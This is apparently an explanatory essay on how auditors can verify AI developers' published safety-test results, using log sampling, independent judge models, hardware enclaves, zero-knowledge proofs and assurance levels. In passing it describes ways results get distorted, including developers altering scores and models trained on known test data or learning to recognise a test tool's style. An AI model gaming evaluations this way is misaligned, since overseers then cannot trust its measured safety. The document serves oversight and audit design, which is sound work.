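This holds whether the log has ten thousand transcripts or ten million, so checking an enormous log needn't take more work than checking a moderately large one. The auditor must choose the sample itself, after the developer has lodged the digest. Otherwise the developer could make sure those 150 transcripts had honest scores.

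The required sample grows quickly as alterations become rarer, which matters because the most dangerous outputs are often the rarest. If 40 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, changing the scores of 20 of them would halve the published rate. Those 20 are 0.2% of the log, so a sample of 150 would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one. The auditor would need roughly 1,500 transcripts to get back to a 95% chance.

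An auditor may not recognise an altered score in its sample, because honest scorers also disagree. If the auditor's scores would differ from honest ones on 5% of transcripts, a sample of 150 would contain seven or eight honest disagreements. Three altered scores would raise the total to about ten, which could easily be chance. The auditor can get a cleaner comparison by rerunning the developer's own judge model with the recorded settings, since most of the scores should then match. This requires the same version of the judge, which its maker may have withdrawn. The auditor should also look at the direction of the disagreements. Honest ones would usually go both ways, while someone trying to improve a result would change scores only from harmful to harmless.

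Rescoring can't detect an invented transcript, or one that came from a safer model than the developer named. To catch either problem, the auditor has to repeat some of the tests on the model itself. This costs more, and the answers will vary from run to run, so the auditor would compare overall rates instead of individual answers.

### Using a second tool

An investment bank's separate model exposed the coding error at Moody's. An AI auditor could likewise process the whole log with software from another source and a judge model from another company.

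It helps to compare the two tools in stages. First, the auditor gives both tools the same scores and has each compute the final rate. This step is only counting, so any difference means that one tool has a bug or that the tools follow different rules, for instance about unfinished runs. Then each tool's judge scores the transcripts, and a person reads those on which the judges differ. If the judges disagree on 3% of 10,000 transcripts, the person reads 300 and would probably find many of the 20 altered scores that a random sample of 150 might miss.

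The two tools need to differ in the parts that could introduce errors. Two scoring programs that read logs from Inspect will both miss anything Inspect failed to record. Judge models from different companies may also miss the same problems, so a person should read some of the transcripts that both judges score the same way.

### Linking each sentence to its data

A drafting tool can turn correct scores into a misleading sentence. The tool can make this easier to catch by attaching a link to every factual sentence. The link for "2.2% of responses were harmful" would lead to the log's digest, the version of the scoring code, the judge model's instructions, the rule for unfinished runs and the registered plan. An auditor could follow any sentence back to the transcripts, and a reader without access to them could still see that the denominator was 900.

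*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for one of these links. The design would prove which approved model, scoring instructions and prompt produced a score, and that nobody altered the output afterwards. It is meant for grant applications, but a judge model that scores safety tests would need much the same record.

Conclusions such as "the model is safe to release" are harder to link because they depend on several tests and a judgement. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope, uncertainties and the material needed to check it. A system card could have the same kind of list.

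Links let an auditor find unsupported sentences but not omissions. To find those, the auditor would also have to check that each registered test appears in the document.

### Signed results from protected hardware

The methods so far require the auditor to see at least some of the log, or to rely on software running on the developer's computers. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, avoids part of this problem. It is an area of a computer chip whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key.

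In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves to run safety tests. The auditor loads its encrypted test code and questions into the enclave, and the developer loads its encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with a signed statement that includes digests of the model, code and questions. A user who later sends the model a prompt can also get proof that the reply came from the audited model.

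The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, mostly because these enclaves worked only on general-purpose processors, which run AI models slowly. Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, so the signed result accurately described the compressed version rather than the original. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original.

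Newer graphics chips have largely removed the speed problem. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With a good configuration, the protection slowed a model by about 1–3%, even one with 229 billion parameters spread over several chips. Poor configurations slowed models by 30–40%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. These speed measurements don't show whether the protection would stop an attacker.

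Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's PySyft software has run mutually protected tests for Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA chips, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Enclaves now seem fast enough for large models, so the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and trust.

Everyone involved has to trust the chip maker, whose biggest customers may include AI developers. Researchers have also found ways to attack earlier enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can decide which signature to believe. But this puts the model and the questions in several enclaves, and an attacker who breaks any one of them can steal both. An attestation also confirms only which code ran, so if the auditor's code drops unfinished runs, the enclave will sign the wrong rate.

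### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It is a piece of data that lets a reader verify the result of a calculation without seeing the private numbers used in it. Here, those numbers are the model's weights, the values that training produces.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from switching models later. It then runs the test and turns the calculation into a very large set of equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a reader can check these equations without redoing the calculation. Many steps in a neural network are sums, and a reader can verify a sum by asking the developer a series of random questions, a method called sumcheck. Each answer halves the remaining problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.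 A developer that lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts these proofs to audits. The auditor chooses what to measure, the developer commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. Because the weights are fixed before the developer sees the texts, the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts.

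Checking a proof is quick, but making one is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. The table shows the resource requirements that researchers have demonstrated.

| System | Model size | What the proof covers | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | One pass through 2,048 tokens | Just under 15 minutes |
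| DeepProve, also as reported by Xia and colleagues | 124 million | A whole generated answer | 1 minute per 174 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations in one pass through 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | The same | 41–59 seconds |

At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test texts would take about 36 hours on one graphics chip. That is practical for an annual audit, but this simple test measures only the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal of a harmful request. A proof of a Petri result would have to cover three models over conversations of up to 30 turns, and the leading developers' models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

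The computing time required may be falling fast. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, though they warn that the published speeds aren't directly comparable. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that cuts the developer's computing time for a 7-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds, but it relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography, and its proofs are megabytes in size instead of 183 kilobytes.

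For now, enclaves are more practical for large models, and proofs are more attractive when the parties don't trust the same chip maker. Both can certify that a calculation was done correctly, but not that the test measured the right thing.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Readers of an audit report need to know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

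| Level | What the auditor assumes | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of the company's statements are true | Dangers that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
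| AAL-3 | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Very little | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing the system and reading documents the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees samples of the testing logs and repeats some of the company's own evaluations, so it could first discover at this level that the hypothetical 2.2% should be 3%. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, tamper-evident records and several audit teams with no shared dependencies, which would presumably rule out teams that all used Inspect.

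Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were unsure about both. Their cost estimates are also very uncertain.

The levels help readers judge what a clean report rules out. A company could hide its worst results and still get an AAL-1 report that finds no problems. But auditors can adopt a higher level's easier methods without meeting that whole level. Keeping tamper-evident records across a company's whole infrastructure belongs to AAL-4 and would be a major project. Depositing digests of the safety test logs alone would take very little work, and a developer could do it for an AAL-1 audit.

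### Bad tests, open tests and secret logs

A developer could seal its logs, register its plan and pass every check on its scores, and still mislead readers by choosing the wrong test, such as hate speech prompts to check a hiring system for fairness. To prevent this, someone should question the choice of tests before the results come in. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. *Evaluation Cards* would have a test's builders define exactly what it measures and which claim it supports, so readers can notice when a document claims more.

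The second problem is that outsiders need open test software to find its faults, but a developer can train its model on anything it can read. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can earn a valid cryptographic certificate for over 99% accuracy on test data its maker already knew, then score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The code can stay public if the auditor writes new scenarios for each assessment and keeps them secret until the developer has committed to a model. Brundage and colleagues also recommend secure test environments in which the developer can't watch the test. Otherwise the prompts end up in the developer's records, and the auditor can't safely use them again.

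New scenarios are expensive and make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. An auditor could keep some old scenarios for comparison and base its conclusion on the new ones. A large gap between the two sets of scores would suggest that the developer had trained on the old scenarios. Even new scenarios may not solve the problem completely, because a model might learn to recognise the general style of a widely used tool such as Petri.

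The third problem is secrecy. Logs of weapons tests can contain dangerous instructions, and other logs contain trade secrets or personal data, so only a few people can check them. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for research papers, which could also work for system cards. Researchers would publish the evidence for a claim unless publishing it created a real risk. In that case, they would show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If even that were too dangerous, they could still describe the work, but couldn't use it to conclude that a model was below a danger threshold or safe to release.

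This last rule would be controversial because it applies to the tests that matter most. A developer could object that it would lose credit for its biological weapons testing because it handled the material responsibly. But readers can't tell that developer from one whose tests were poor. A government institute with security-cleared staff could probably review most such logs, and an enclave could run the auditor's scoring code on the rest without anyone reading them. The auditor would first need to test that code thoroughly on transcripts that people were allowed to read.
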